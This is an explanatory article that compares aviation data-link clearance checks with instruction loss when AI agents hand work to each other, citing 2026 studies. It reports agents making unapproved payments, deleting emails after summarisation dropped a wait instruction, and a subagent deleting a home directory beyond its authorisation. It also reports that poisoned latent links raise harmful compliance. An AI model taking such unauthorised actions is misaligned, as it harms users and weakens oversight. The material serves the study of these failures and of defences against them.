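Pilots can also read a message correctly and still load the wrong route. In 2022, the FAA recorded 20 deviations at Teterboro Airport, near New York (Shieff, 2023, *CPDLC Gotcha*). Before takeoff, the crews received a message that changed part of their route. When they loaded it, they also needed to re-enter by hand the departure procedure, the published path out of the airport. They did not, and controllers had to act quickly to keep them away from other traffic.

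The crew has to re-enter the procedure even if it has not changed. One pilot who did not re-enter it pointed out that the procedure was the same in both clearances and the crew had already loaded and discussed it. The FAA acknowledges in its 2024 update that its system cannot send departure procedures in loadable form, and that entering them by hand can lead to errors.

The same type of message can also mislead crews because it clears them to a point "via" other points, which some displays hide until the crew loads the route. AIN's *Pilot Errors Prompt FAA Alert on CPDLC Procedures* (2023) reports that some pilots thought they could fly straight to the last point. In US airspace, controllers' software now adds the full route as text, but Cardosi and Lennertz found no data on how well this works. Route messages have also caused trouble over the North Atlantic, where the Canadian control centre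 at Gander began sending amended routes by CPDLC in December 2024, partly to reduce readback errors (OPSGROUP, *NAT CPDLC Route Uplinks*). AIN's *FAA InFO Warns of CPDLC Route Uplink Errors in North Atlantic Airspace* (2026) reports more pilot errors and congestion.

A spoken readback might not have caught the Teterboro mistakes, because a pilot could have repeated the whole clearance correctly while the computer held a route without the departure procedure. Catching that mismatch requires a conformance check, which compares the loaded route with the clearance.

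### "Expect 13,000 feet"

*CPDLC Domestic Operational Issues* (2023), an alert bulletin from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), includes a captain's account of a misread departure clearance. NASA passes on such reports but cannot assess their accuracy.

In May 2023, the crew of a small jet preparing to fly to Teterboro received a clearance to "climb via SID", which meant following the altitudes in the published departure procedure. They were cleared only to 5,000 feet. The clearance also included "expect 13000 ft", which meant that they would probably be cleared to that altitude later. Both pilots misread "expect" as "except" and concluded that they could ignore the published limit and climb to 13,000 feet.

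The crew's misreading was plausible because controllers do sometimes say "climb via the SID, except maintain" followed by an altitude, and the only altitude in the message was 13,000 feet. The pilots had to look at the departure procedure to find the 5,000-foot limit.

The crew set 13,000 feet on the autopilot panel and took off. On first contact with the departure controller, the captain said that they were passing 2,300 feet and climbing to 13,000. This was in effect a late readback, because it told the controller what altitude the crew intended to reach, but she did not correct it. The crew then got an automatic alert about an aircraft above them. They assumed that they were climbing too fast and slowed the climb, but kept the same target altitude. The mistake emerged only when the controller asked what altitude they were climbing to. She told them that the clearance had been to 5,000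 feet, then let them continue to 13,000.

The text message had therefore removed the first chance to catch the error, and the controller missed the second. The captain suggested adding the top altitude to the message, so that it would include "5000" as well as "13000", and having CPDLC detect a wrong altitude on the autopilot panel. Having software send back an exact copy of the message would not have exposed the mistake, because the copy would have contained "expect" while both pilots still thought the word was "except".

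### Why each pilot should read silently first

When a clearance comes by voice, both pilots hear it at the same time and can each interpret it before they compare. Text can remove this independent check if one pilot reads the message aloud, because the other then tends to see on the screen what they have just heard. In 2019, a first officer received a clearance containing the word "except" and read it to the captain as "expect", the reverse of the 2023 case. The captain then looked at the message and acknowledged the version the first officer had read out.

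Under the international manual for data link, each pilot should therefore read the message silently before the two discuss it, and they should do both before the crew sends WILCO or acts on the clearance. Cardosi and Lennertz accept in their 2017 report that busy crews may not manage this for every message, and they consider it less important for a simple change of radio frequency. But they insist on it for any clearance that changes the aircraft's path. In a 2015 review of seven airlines, they found that only one taught the silent procedure. Two told one pilot to read the message aloud, and four specified no procedure.

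Nobody knows how many errors silent reading would prevent. In the 13,000-foot case, both pilots misread the word, and in several crews that missed "AT [time]," both pilots had read the message. If each pilot overlooked a condition once in 100 messages and their mistakes were independent, both would overlook it once in 10,000. If half of the mistakes had a cause that affected both pilots, such as a confusing layout, both would overlook it about once in 200. Silent reading keeps one pilot from influencing the other, but both still have the same display and often the same expectations.

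The advice partly applies to a checker model, a language model that evaluates another agent's message or decision. If the checker receives the first agent's summary before the original request, it may follow that summary, as the captain followed the first officer. Designers can control what a checker is given more strictly than an airline can control what pilots say to each other. But if the checker and the first agent use the same model, they may share more misreadings than two pilots do.

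Silent reading also takes time. Another crew in the NASA bulletin received three messages in under two minutes while descending towards Chicago Midway. They answered the first. They followed the second, to cross a point at 11,000 feet, but never pressed the accept button, which was on page two, and they missed the third. Here the reply system helped, because the controller saw that two answers were missing and radioed the crew. CHIRP's *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) growing pains*, a British safety newsletter that reprints the report, asks controllers not to send messages faster than a crew can handle.

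## Does it help to have the aircraft's computer send back the route it will fly?

The crews at Teterboro accepted one route and took off with another in the flight management computer, a mistake that neither WILCO nor a spoken readback reveals. Since 2016, controllers on the North Atlantic have been able to get the route directly from the computer. This probably prevents deviations, but when crews at Gander, in Canada, began answering at the wrong moment, controllers also had many alerts to sort out.

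### How the route check works

Once an aircraft has passed the waypoint where it enters oceanic airspace, the ground system sends it the CPDLC message CONFIRM ASSIGNED ROUTE. The flight computer fills in a reply with the route it is set to fly, and the crew reviews the route and presses SEND. Software on the ground then compares the reply with the cleared route. The crew gets another message only if the two routes differ or the crew does not answer.

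The check began when planners introduced tracks that used half degrees of latitude. OPSGROUP (2016) pointed out that "5030N 30W" looks a little too similar to "50N 30W". The two points are 30 nautical miles apart, and a pilot could read one back correctly but type in the other. Trautvetter's *Fans 1/A Aircraft on NAT Will Need To 'Confirm' Route* gives the same reason for the new message.

Some cockpit screens make this error hard to see. ICAO's *OESB* (2025), a bulletin on common oceanic errors, warns pilots that a screen may show 58°30′ north as "N58". The ground software should still catch the error if the reply contains the stored position, not the shortened label.

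The route sent back by the aircraft's computer can reveal a typing error, a misunderstanding or a route that nobody loaded. A voice readback can miss these because it only repeats the words of the clearance. Checking the returned route does not catch a wrong clearance if the ground system holds the same wrong route.

In the refund example, the closest equivalent is to read the order number, amount and currency in the tool call the payments agent has prepared, instead of asking the agent what it understood. These details should be compared with what Alice typed, because the handoff may already contain a wrong limit.

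### Checks that need no reply from the crew

Aircraft over the ocean also automatically report their next two waypoints, which ICAO calls NEXT and NEXT+1. The ground software compares these with the cleared route too. Each report covers only a short stretch of the crossing, but it does not depend on a pilot pressing a button, and later reports can reveal a mistake the crew made after confirming the route.

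Other automatic reports show what the aircraft is already doing. In one of ICAO's examples, a crew accepted a clearance to start climbing in half an hour but began at once. About a minute after sending the clearance, the controller received an automatic warning, but the aircraft was already climbing.

The altitude that pilots select on the autopilot panel can give an earlier warning. Some aircraft transmit it, and the controller's display can highlight a difference from the cleared level. The crew that misread "expect 13000 ft" had set 13,000 feet on the panel before takeoff. Such a display might have shown the departure controller the error while the aircraft was still below its 5,000-foot limit. It would help less if a crew missed "AT [time]", because the selected altitude does not show when the crew intends to climb.

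OPSGROUP's *Safety Net on the NAT* describes much better performance in the second half of 2019, after controllers received tools that compared selected altitudes with cleared ones and monitored assigned routes. The effect of the altitude comparison alone is unknown, because the route tools were also introduced and satellites began giving controllers more frequent position reports at around the same time.

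### How many deviations do the checks prevent?

ICAO concludes in both its *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2024) and its *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2025) that the route query and the waypoint reports "are proving to be of benefit". It bases this on yearly counts of errors and of how controllers caught them. There is no comparison group of equipped aircraft without the query, because every suitably equipped aircraft receives it.

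The most relevant events are those in which a crew flew, or was about to fly, its original flight-plan route instead of the one the controller had cleared. Figures marked "about" come from multiplying ICAO's published percentages and rates.

| North Atlantic | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported events of all kinds | 478 | 661 |
| Planned route instead of cleared route | 119 | about 258 |
| Of these, prevented by a controller | 82 (69%) | about 232 (90%) |
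| Of these, actual deviations | 37 | about 26 |
| All actual lateral deviations | 186 | about 210 |
| Total time on an unprotected route | about 159 minutes | about 135 minutes |
| Estimated lateral collision risk, in fatal accidents per billion flight hours | 8.1 | 4.9 |

Crews made more than twice as many of these route mistakes in 2025, but fewer of them ended with an aircraft off its cleared route. This is good evidence that controllers' checks work as a group, but weaker evidence for the route query itself, because controllers also had the waypoint reports and satellite positions. ICAO particularly credits the satellite positions with reducing the time that aircraft spent on unprotected routes.

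The 90% figure may also overstate how well the checks work. Some crews would have noticed their mistake without help, but if a controller reached them first, the controller would still have recorded a prevented deviation. The total number of lateral deviations rose partly because crews avoiding bad weather followed the wrong procedure, an error that comparing routes cannot prevent.

### Why the North Atlantic dropped its oceanic clearance

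For decades, crews received a separate clearance for the ocean crossing, a practice from when controllers relied on long-range radio and kept aircraft far apart. ICAO's *NAT Oceanic Clearance Removal* (2026) explains that better technology had made this clearance unnecessary, and lists the route query and the waypoint reports among the improvements. The check on what crews had loaded was therefore one reason to stop telling every crew explicitly what to fly.

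Reykjavik and Santa Maria stopped issuing oceanic clearances in March 2024. Gander and Bodø followed in December. Shanwick, on the eastern side of the ocean, will continue to issue them until further notice, according to ICAO's *Summary of Discussions and Conclusions of the Sixty Second Meeting* (2026). OPSGROUP reports that Gander's difficulties were one reason for Shanwick's delay.

Under the new procedure at Gander, an eastbound crew sends a "request for clearance" 60 to 90 minutes before reaching the entry point. Despite its name, the request only gives controllers information for planning. The crew receives the automatic reply "RCL RECEIVED" and continues on its existing clearance unless a controller changes it. If the controller changes the route, the crew receives the new one as "CLEARED TO [position] VIA [route clearance]" and loads it into the flight computer.

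The main change was that most crews no longer received an oceanic clearance, while those with a new route had to load it from an unfamiliar message. NBAA (2026), the American business aviation association, describes the change as a move from voice to text, which is only partly right because crews could already receive the old clearance as text over an earlier data link.

The region's planning group had already encouraged the use of loadable routes after oceanic entry to reduce errors of 10 nautical miles or more, according to ICAO's *Summary of Discussions and Conclusions of the Fifty-Sixth Meeting* (2021).

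### Gander's first four months

Canada gave its results to the other North Atlantic countries in NAT IMG's *OCR Update from Canada* (2025). From 3 December 2024 to 31 March 2025, Gander handled 69,375 eastbound flights and recorded 123 lateral events. Eight were actual deviations, and controllers prevented a deviation in the other 115.

In the five months before the change, they had prevented 17. The monthly average rose from about 3 to about 29 after it. The monthly count was still climbing, from 21 in December to 54 in March, during the quietest season of the year.

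In the last three days of March, controllers had to stop 15 aircraft from leaving their cleared routes. Five crews had loaded only part of the new route, and one had not loaded it at all. Another crew thought the message allowed it to fly directly to the point where the route left the ocean. Canada suspected a ground-system or flight-planning problem in three of the 15 cases, so the crews may not have been at fault in every case.

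Many other crews called before loading anything. On three days earlier in March, Gander sent 89 route changes by CPDLC, and 71 of them (80%) led to a voice conversation. Some pilots could not see the whole route on their screens. Others were reluctant to press LOAD, or got fuel warnings because the computer had calculated that the aircraft would turn round.

Part of the trouble came from the messages themselves. OPSGROUP (2026) explains that an amended route could end at a waypoint with no connection to the rest of the flight plan. The computer then showed a gap, and the crew had to join the two parts by hand.

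Some crews also mistook the reply "RCL RECEIVED", which confirmed only delivery, for permission. During the first two months, 60 crews told Gander that they were ready to climb to the level they had requested, and another 68 were unsure whether they had been cleared to it. On one day in March, controllers received 96 requests for an oceanic clearance, which no longer existed. An agent that asks to make a refund and gets back "received" could also mistake the reply for approval, so the software needs different replies for receipt and approval.

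### Crews who confirmed the old route

The route check was supposed to catch crews who accepted a new route without loading it. In January 2026, FAA notice InFO 26005, *Failure to Promptly/Correctly Load Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) Route Uplinks*, described how the check could go wrong. Gander normally sends CONFIRM ASSIGNED ROUTE about five minutes after a crew accepts a new route with WILCO. Some crews answered the query before they had loaded the whole route, so the aircraft's computer sent the old route, which was still active, and the ground software raised an alert.

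Suppose a crew accepts a new route at 12:01, receives the query at 12:06, presses SEND at 12:07 and finishes loading the new route at 12:09. The alert at 12:07 is correct because the aircraft is still set to fly the wrong route. The crew fixes this two minutes later, but the controller can't tell whether the crew is still loading the new route or has forgotten it, and so has to check.

The order of the crew's steps therefore matters. In one passage of its October 2025 bulletin, ICAO tells crews to load and check the route, send WILCO, and then activate the route. If a crew pauses before activating it, the screen shows the new route, but the computer would still send the old one. NAV CANADA, the company that runs Canadian air traffic control, now tells crews in *AIP Canada Supplement 065/2026* (2026) to load, review and activate the route before sending WILCO. If they follow this order, the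 five minutes do not begin until the new route is active in the computer. WILCO is also better evidence that the route has changed, because the crew sends it after making the change.

### Voice, and then text again

On 5 May 2025, Gander went back to voice for route changes before the entry point. NAV CANADA's *AIP Canada Supplement 130/2025* (2025) gives controllers' workload and pilots' confusion as the reasons. Gander kept the route check. According to OPSGROUP, the centres at Moncton and Montreal continued to send route changes by CPDLC. Gander's controllers also started telling eastbound crews their oceanic level on first contact, which restored part of the old clearance's function.

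Gander resumed the text messages on 3 July 2026. According to NAV CANADA, an amended route now rejoins the filed flight plan automatically, without a gap. It is not yet clear whether crews make fewer mistakes with the new version. ICAO did not endorse its 2025 figures until July 2026, so the annual count covering the restart may not appear until mid-2027.

### Did the route messages cause the errors?

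The aviation press has reported 475 lateral errors in 2025, 71% more than the year before, and 600 errors of all kinds, up 29%. NBAA and OPSGROUP both credit the North Atlantic Central Monitoring Agency, which collects these reports, but NBAA attributes the 475 errors to Gander alone and OPSGROUP to the whole North Atlantic. OPSGROUP's reading is more likely, because ICAO counts only 661 events of every kind across the region. ICAO's total rose 38% and is higher than the 600 reported in the press, so the two counts do not include quite the same things.

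If the 475 errors cover the region, controllers probably caught more than half of them in time, since ICAO's rate implies only about 210 actual lateral deviations.

ICAO attributes the rise in events mainly to the removal of oceanic clearances, and says most of the additional reports came from Gander in early 2025, when the centre combined the removal with CPDLC route messages. Flight hours grew by only about 6%, so traffic cannot explain much of the rise. The timing fits the route messages fairly well, since reports rose when Gander introduced them and returned to normal in the second half of 2025, after it went back to voice. Reykjavik and Santa Maria had removed their clearances nine months before Gander without a comparable surge, which also suggests the removal alone was not enough to cause one.

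This still doesn't isolate the effect of using text instead of voice. By the time the number of reports fell, crews had had months to learn the new procedure, Canada had run an information campaign, and controllers were announcing oceanic levels by radio. The faulty route connections might have caused trouble for any crew that loaded them, even if it understood the message. Pilots had also misread "CLEARED TO [position] VIA" before Gander's change, which is why the FAA issued its 2023 alert.

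Better detection probably raised the count as well. Canada monitored the new procedure closely, and a mistake that a controller catches is recorded even if the aircraft never leaves its route. ICAO accepts that the increase in reports in 2024 may partly reflect better detection, and it treats controllers' interventions as a sign that the system is working. But more careful recording would not explain why four out of five route messages led to a conversation, so the confusion at Gander was real, though its exact size is uncertain. Later counts may also be hard to compare, because the planning group changed its definitions of lateral events in 2026.

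### False alarms, and who deals with them

Canada also recorded "many" false positives but gave no rate. Some came from unexpected data in the crews' replies, and others from poor connections. The software cannot check a route that a pilot types as free text, and a correct route is harder to match when the crew has added waypoints for its own planning. On some aircraft, the SEND prompt occasionally fails to appear.

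A pilot who commented on OPSGROUP's article described a case between a false alarm and a real one. The crew loaded a new route that changed a single waypoint, and the computer kept two copies of another. Gander noticed the duplicate, and the crew deleted it. The controllers could see the corrected route only after two more queries.

The software only reports a mismatch. Gulfstream's *CPDLC Confirm Assigned Route* tells pilots that the controller and the crew are responsible for acting on it. While the aircraft flies on, the controller has to work out which route is wrong and contact the crew, and the crew has to correct the computer. This is a good use of a controller's time when there are few alerts, but at Gander the alerts arrived along with hundreds of questions from other crews. The FAA warns that the alerts may distract controllers from more important work.

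Timing is easier with a refund because it can wait. The payment software could compare the prepared payment with Alice's request and hold the money until the two match, even if the agent needed another five minutes. If they never match, someone still has to decide whether the agent, the request or the comparison is wrong.

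## What is lost when one AI agent hands an instruction to another?

When one AI agent hands work to another, the facts needed for the task usually get through, but the conditions attached to them often do not. In experiments from 2026, with nobody attacking the systems, agents lost requirements to wait for a security review, to keep an appointment private and to issue no payments before the user approved them. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss and distinguishes it from tampering, which signed lists of requirements can help to detect.

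### Why a handoff is a rewriting

A CPDLC clearance appears in the cockpit in the words the controller sent, but the payments agent in the refund example gets only the orchestrator's rewording of Alice's request. Claude's subagents, the helper agents that Anthropic's model can start, normally work this way. Anthropic tells developers that a subagent starts without the earlier conversation and gets only a written prompt from the parent agent. The parent then gets back only the subagent's final message. The exception is a "fork", which starts with a copy of the conversation.

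A pilot in doubt can reread the clearance, but rereading the handoff won't help a payments agent if the orchestrator left out a $200 limit. Nothing in the message would show that the limit existed, and reading it back word for word would only repeat the omission.

Some systems pass on more. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI systems, the second agent sees the whole message history by default, according to UK AISI's *Multi Agent* page. But Inspect removes the system messages, which usually hold the developer's standing instructions, because they can confuse an agent with a different role. If the refund limit appeared only in the orchestrator's system message, the payments agent would not see it.

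### Still mentioned, but no longer blocking

An agent can also pass on a requirement without conveying that it is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send a redacted summary to a vendor before a deadline. Policy requires a security review before anyone shares the document outside the company, and the approval is missing.

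1. A reviewing agent reads the full policy, reports the missing approval as an obstacle and recommends requesting it.
2. A second agent writes the handoff. It mentions the approval but calls it "a formality" that can come later, and recommends sending the summary.
3. The executor, the agent that acts, cannot see the policy. It acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

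Sun and colleagues call a requirement semantically available if the handoff still mentions it, and operationally preserved only if the handoff still makes the action wait until someone has met it. They call it deactivated if the handoff has turned it into a caveat, postponed it, left it out or dropped the details needed to act on it. In the vendor example, nobody granted the approval between the first step and the last, and the approval requirement is semantically available but deactivated.

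The main experiment had 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. The reviewing agent correctly identified the obstacle in every one, so the loss came after the review. In some episodes, the handoff passed the obstacle on directly. In the others, the researchers had the writer shorten the handoff, fit it into an existing plan or change it in some other way that might weaken it.

| How the handoff treated the obstacle | Episodes | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
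|---|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened it but kept a fixed set of fields | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |
| Cited a similar past case | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval for a later agent to sort out (ownership deferral) | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Shortened it over several steps (multihop compression) | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |

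Multihop compression damaged almost every message, but ownership deferral led to forbidden actions almost twice as often as compression did. One likely reason is that ownership deferral can leave something that looks like permission. In one of the paper's examples, an old memory note seems to authorise the action, and the executor inherits the duty to check this, with no one named as responsible. When a summary has only lost details, the executor has less reason to go ahead.

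The forbidden-action rates also depend on the executor's instructions. Sun and colleagues told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative, stop for an explicit obstacle and continue past a caveat. In the vendor example, it roughly followed those instructions. Another weakness of the multihop figure is that one model wrote the whole chain of summaries in a single response. The researchers repeated the test in two common agent frameworks and found a similar pattern, though with only eight episodes per condition in each.

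Deciding whether a message still blocks an action takes some judgement, and the main results relied partly on labels from the model that wrote the handoff. As a check, five other models judged 240 handoffs without being told how the researchers had produced them. Their majority verdict matched the original verdict in 93% of the cases they could decide.

### A safe action can hide a damaged message

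Sun and colleagues next took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and gave each to two versions of the executor, for 128 runs. The executor chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. The researchers then added four statements to each handoff: that the action must stop, what was missing, who could supply it and what the agent could safely do meanwhile. With these additions, the executor never chose a forbidden action, and it recognised the obstacle in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%.

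The instruction to stop mattered more than the reason for it. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only the stop label cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%, while adding only the missing prerequisite left them at 73.4%. An orchestrator that only tells the payments agent "the refund has no approval yet" may therefore prevent far fewer unapproved refunds than one that adds "do not pay".

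The researchers also left the 64 handoffs unchanged and told the executor to check whether it had authorisation. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, or two runs in 128, although 95.3% of the handoffs were still deactivated. A test of only the final action would have rated this system nearly perfect.

An inaccurate handoff can cause harm later even if the first agent to receive it doesn't act on it. Suppose the payments agent checks Alice's limit and refuses a $2,000 refund, but the handoff describing the limit as a formality stays in the customer's file. The refusal doesn't correct the file, so another agent that opens it a week later, without the same instruction to check, may pay the refund. By contrast, an air traffic controller who corrects a pilot's bad readback over the radio also corrects what the pilot believes.

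### Facts survive summaries better than rules do

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, measured what short summaries leave out. They wrote 36 workplace scenarios in which a conversation contained both useful facts and rules limiting their use, such as "for the coordinator only". One model summarised each conversation for the next agent, and another scored how well the summary preserved each fact and rule, from 0 (missing) to 1 (fully preserved).

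With a limit of 25 words, GPT-5-mini's average score for rules fell from 0.95 to 0.69, while its score for facts stayed above 0.99. Two other models scored 0.58 and 0.56 for rules. Depending on the model, between 25% and 39% of the rules were lost entirely, but none of the facts were.

The cause remains unknown. Wang and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, that models treat rules as background comments, by labelling the same rules "instructions" instead of "context". The scores changed by at most about 0.07, sometimes up and sometimes down.

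They also tested how clearly a surviving rule had to speak. They gave a second agent a private fact, such as an appointment with an immigration lawyer, and asked it to write something for an audience that should not learn of it. Out of 48 attempts, GPT-5-mini leaked the fact:

- 44 times with no rule
- 35 times with "use discretion"
- 6 times with "please consider not disclosing"
- 2 times with a plain statement that the fact was confidential

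By this count, which looked for exact phrases and known aliases, a vague rule was only a little better than none.

A handoff can also help, and an agent may not follow the original words even when it has them. GPT-5-mini leaked the fact 20 times out of 48 when it worked from the original material with the full rule, and twice when it received a handoff with an explicit rule.

### When the orchestrator never hears what a subagent found

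Requirements can also get lost when agents report back up the chain. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) built 100 versions of a bank's customer checks. In some, an agent had to find a fact that obliged the bank to refer the case to someone senior, while in others the fact showed that a referral was unnecessary. They compared one agent working alone, a three-stage pipeline, and an orchestrator with subagents.

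On cases where the fact had to cross two boundaries between agents, the results depended heavily on the model:

| Facts lost after an agent had found them | One agent | Pipeline | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 (0%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 (0%) | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single agent's 0% is true by definition, since it never hands anything over. But the subagents were warned in their prompts that the coordinating agent would receive only their report.

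One case involved a customer who had the same name as a politically exposed person, someone whose public position calls for extra checks. The customer's date of birth and nationality showed that they were different people. If the subagent's report left this out, the orchestrator referred an innocent customer. In another case, the missing fact was a hidden owner, and the bank failed to investigate. In both cases, one agent dropped the fact and another made the wrong decision.

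With Qwen, the orchestrator's team found the important fact in 27 of the 100 cases, against 16 for the single agent. But it lost 22 of those 27 facts, so only five reached the agent that had to decide.

These results show where facts disappear more clearly than they show how much handoffs harm the bank. The agents handled only 8 of 596 cases entirely correctly, so most would have failed anyway. The benchmark also checks each handoff for set terms, so it might count an unusual paraphrase as a loss.

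An agent can lose an instruction even without handing it to another agent. Many systems replace a long conversation with a summary, and the same agent then works from that summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but told it not to act yet. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary. After the summary, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Across a wider set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions. Keeping the instructions in a separate list, which the software added back after each summary, raised the share kept to over 90%.

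### Would it help to pass on the whole record?

A sender could pass on everything instead of a summary, but Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, found that this can be expensive when the next agent runs on a different model. In 58,000 runs on 500 real software problems, they had one model start a programming task and another finish it. The second model always received the original task and the files as the first had left them, and the researchers varied what else it received.

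The table shows how much of the stronger model's advantage each arrangement recovered. At 0% the team did no better than the cheaper model alone, and at 100% it matched the stronger one.

| What else the second model received | Cheap to strong, Claude | Cheap to strong, GPT | Strong to cheap, Claude | Strong to cheap, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full record | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| A summary by the first model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
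| A summary by the second model | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| Nothing | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

A strong model taking over from a weaker one did best without the weaker model's notes, perhaps because they led it to repeat the same mistakes. A weak model did need the stronger one's notes, though. With Claude models, passing the full record from the cheap model to the strong one cost $1.61 per task and solved 69% of tasks, while the strong model alone solved 79% for $0.72 per task. Discarding the cheap model's work and starting again with the strong model would have cost only $0.90 per task.

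The penalty depends on the kind of work. On difficult web searches, a strong GPT model that took over with the full record recovered 96% of its advantage, though this still cost more than starting afresh. Ganz and colleagues measured whether the finished work was correct, not whether the agents respected a user's limits, so their results cannot show which arrangement is safest.

They do suggest treating the request and the working notes separately. A new agent may do better without a record of failed attempts, but that is no reason to withhold the request. In the refund example, the payments agent could receive Alice's exact words and a short description of the work so far.

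### Checking each action against the original request

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger way to use the original request, in which separate software compares every tool call with the request instead of relying on agents to remember it. Each of the 600 office tasks included work to do and actions to hold back. In one, agents had to check a company's pending payments and prepare a batch, but issue nothing until the user approved, although the tools for issuing payments were available.

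Without this safeguard, a single agent took a forbidden action in 0.4% of tasks. Teams of equal agents did so in 0.7% and teams with supervisors in 11.7%, and the rate reached 19.8% with three levels of supervisors. The supervised teams also finished the required work in more tasks, 97.1% compared with 86.1% for the teams of equals.

Over 70% of losses happened at the first handoff, however many followed, so the extra levels did not seem to lose more instructions. A larger hierarchy just had more agents who could act on an instruction that was already incomplete. The prompts may also explain part of the difference, since they told supervisors and their workers, but not the teams of equals, to use all relevant tools before finishing. The supervisors' messages had to include a heading for the limits of the user's authorisation, but the limits evidently did not always appear under it.

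Xu and colleagues call their safeguard re-anchoring. For Alice's refund, it would work like this:

1. A separate model reads Alice's request and the list of tools, but none of the messages between agents.
2. It writes a rule for each tool, stating what the tool may do and whether it may do so now, only after approval, or never.
3. The software stores the rules where the other agents cannot change them.
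4. When the payments agent tries to issue a refund, the software compares the call with the rule and then allows it, asks for confirmation or blocks it.

If the orchestrator's handoff changed $200 to $2,000, the rule would still contain $200. The North Atlantic route check works on the same principle, but in Alice's case a model first has to interpret her request, and it can misread her.

Re-anchoring reduced forbidden actions in all six model configurations, for example from 8.6% to 3.1% of tasks with Qwen3.7 Plus and from 9.5% to 5.1% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. It also lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The test had no live user, so the software automatically approved every confirmation request and counted it as a successful interception. The figures therefore do not measure whether a busy supervisor would have answered correctly.

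The researchers also tried passing the rules down the chain with the work, letting each agent tighten them for the next but never loosen them. This almost eliminated forbidden actions, but agents tightened the rules so much that the system also blocked necessary work, including more than half of the required tool calls with Qwen. An agent near the top often cannot foresee what an agent further down will need.

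### Do better models lose less?

Li and Wang's results suggest that how much is lost depends on the model, since gpt-4.1-mini lost far fewer facts than the smaller Qwen model. Sun and colleagues also found large differences between models. GPT-5.4 deactivated requirements in 2.9% of its episodes without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70.4%. With extended reasoning, however, GPT-5.4's rate rose to 17.6%.

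In Xu and colleagues' tests, the most capable model was one of the worst at passing on users' restrictions. Teams made up only of GPT-5.6 Sol lost or weakened the user's restriction in 44.7% of runs, compared with 1.2% for the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. Sol teams still took forbidden actions in only 0.6% of tasks, because the agents at the end of the chain avoided those actions anyway.

That restraint disappeared when Sol led a team of Nano workers, which companies may choose to save money. In teams with supervisors, forbidden actions rose from 1.0% of tasks when every agent was Sol to 24.9% in the mixed team. All-Nano teams averaged about 9.4%, so adding a stronger leader made the Nano workers less safe. A company that tested Sol and Nano separately would have missed this effect.

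These percentages don't show how often requirements get lost in ordinary use, because the tasks are synthetic and several of the handoffs were designed to cause loss. Real agents can often write more than 25 words, and most instructions don't pass through a writer told to stress the deadline. Wang, Goyal and colleagues repeated their test on 493 partly synthetic records written by other researchers, and rules survived even less well, with a score of 0.28.

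Outside the laboratory, the consequences can be serious. In July 2026, according to Xu and colleagues, a user asked a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with access to the whole file system, which the request had not authorised. It is unclear whether a better handoff would have prevented the deletion, but narrower access would have limited the damage.

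### Agents that exchange vectors instead of text

A language model turns the words it reads into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and calculates with them. Some agents use latent communication, in which the sender passes some of these vectors straight to the receiver instead of writing a message.

If both agents use the same model, the sender can hand over its key-value cache, which stores the results of processing all the text so far. *KVMARK* (2026) describes this as a way to keep information that agents lose when they put their state into words, and cites better results in mathematics and programming. If the agents use different models, developers train a small component, called a link, to convert one model's vectors into a form the other can use.

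This could in principle prevent some of the losses that summaries cause, but it leaves no written message to check. Readback and hearback both need something that the sender can recognise. Alice could ask to see a written handoff and notice that her limit was missing, but she could not read a list of vectors, and the receiving agent would have no words to repeat.

Safety measurements so far mostly concern other problems. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how readily teams of small models complied with harmful requests. They trained the links between models only on harmless tasks and did not change the models. When the agents exchanged vectors instead of text, the harmful-compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 4.4 to 31.1 in a two-agent team, from 3.2 to 31.7 in a chain of three, and from 12.5 to 20.8 in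 a team where two experts reported to a third agent.

In the two-agent team, the probability that the receiving model began its answer with a refusal was 0.84 after a text message but 0.29 after vectors. The model was still able to refuse, since forcing its first word to be "Sorry" cut the harmful-compliance score from 31.1 to 1.6. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that the links had learned to steer the receiver towards answering because training rewarded finished tasks, not refusals. They could reduce the problem by retraining the links, again without changing the models. But an attacker could make it worse through the training data. Adding harmful examples to about a tenth of it raised the average score from 27.9 to 58.2.

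Vectors can also carry more information than the receiving agent should get. *LCGuard* (2026) warns that a shared cache may contain private information from the sender's context, and proposes altering the cache before it is sent. An orchestrator that needs to give the payments agent only the order number and the limit could also pass on the rest of the customer's file.

Other work looks for ways to check a message without reading it. *KVMARK* adds a hidden pattern that reveals whether anyone altered the cache on the way. Like the checksum on a CPDLC message, this protects the contents only in transit. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) swaps in a cache from a different case to see whether the message affects the receiver's answer at all. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) cites earlier work that found inspecting the visible text was not enough to catch attacks made through the cache.

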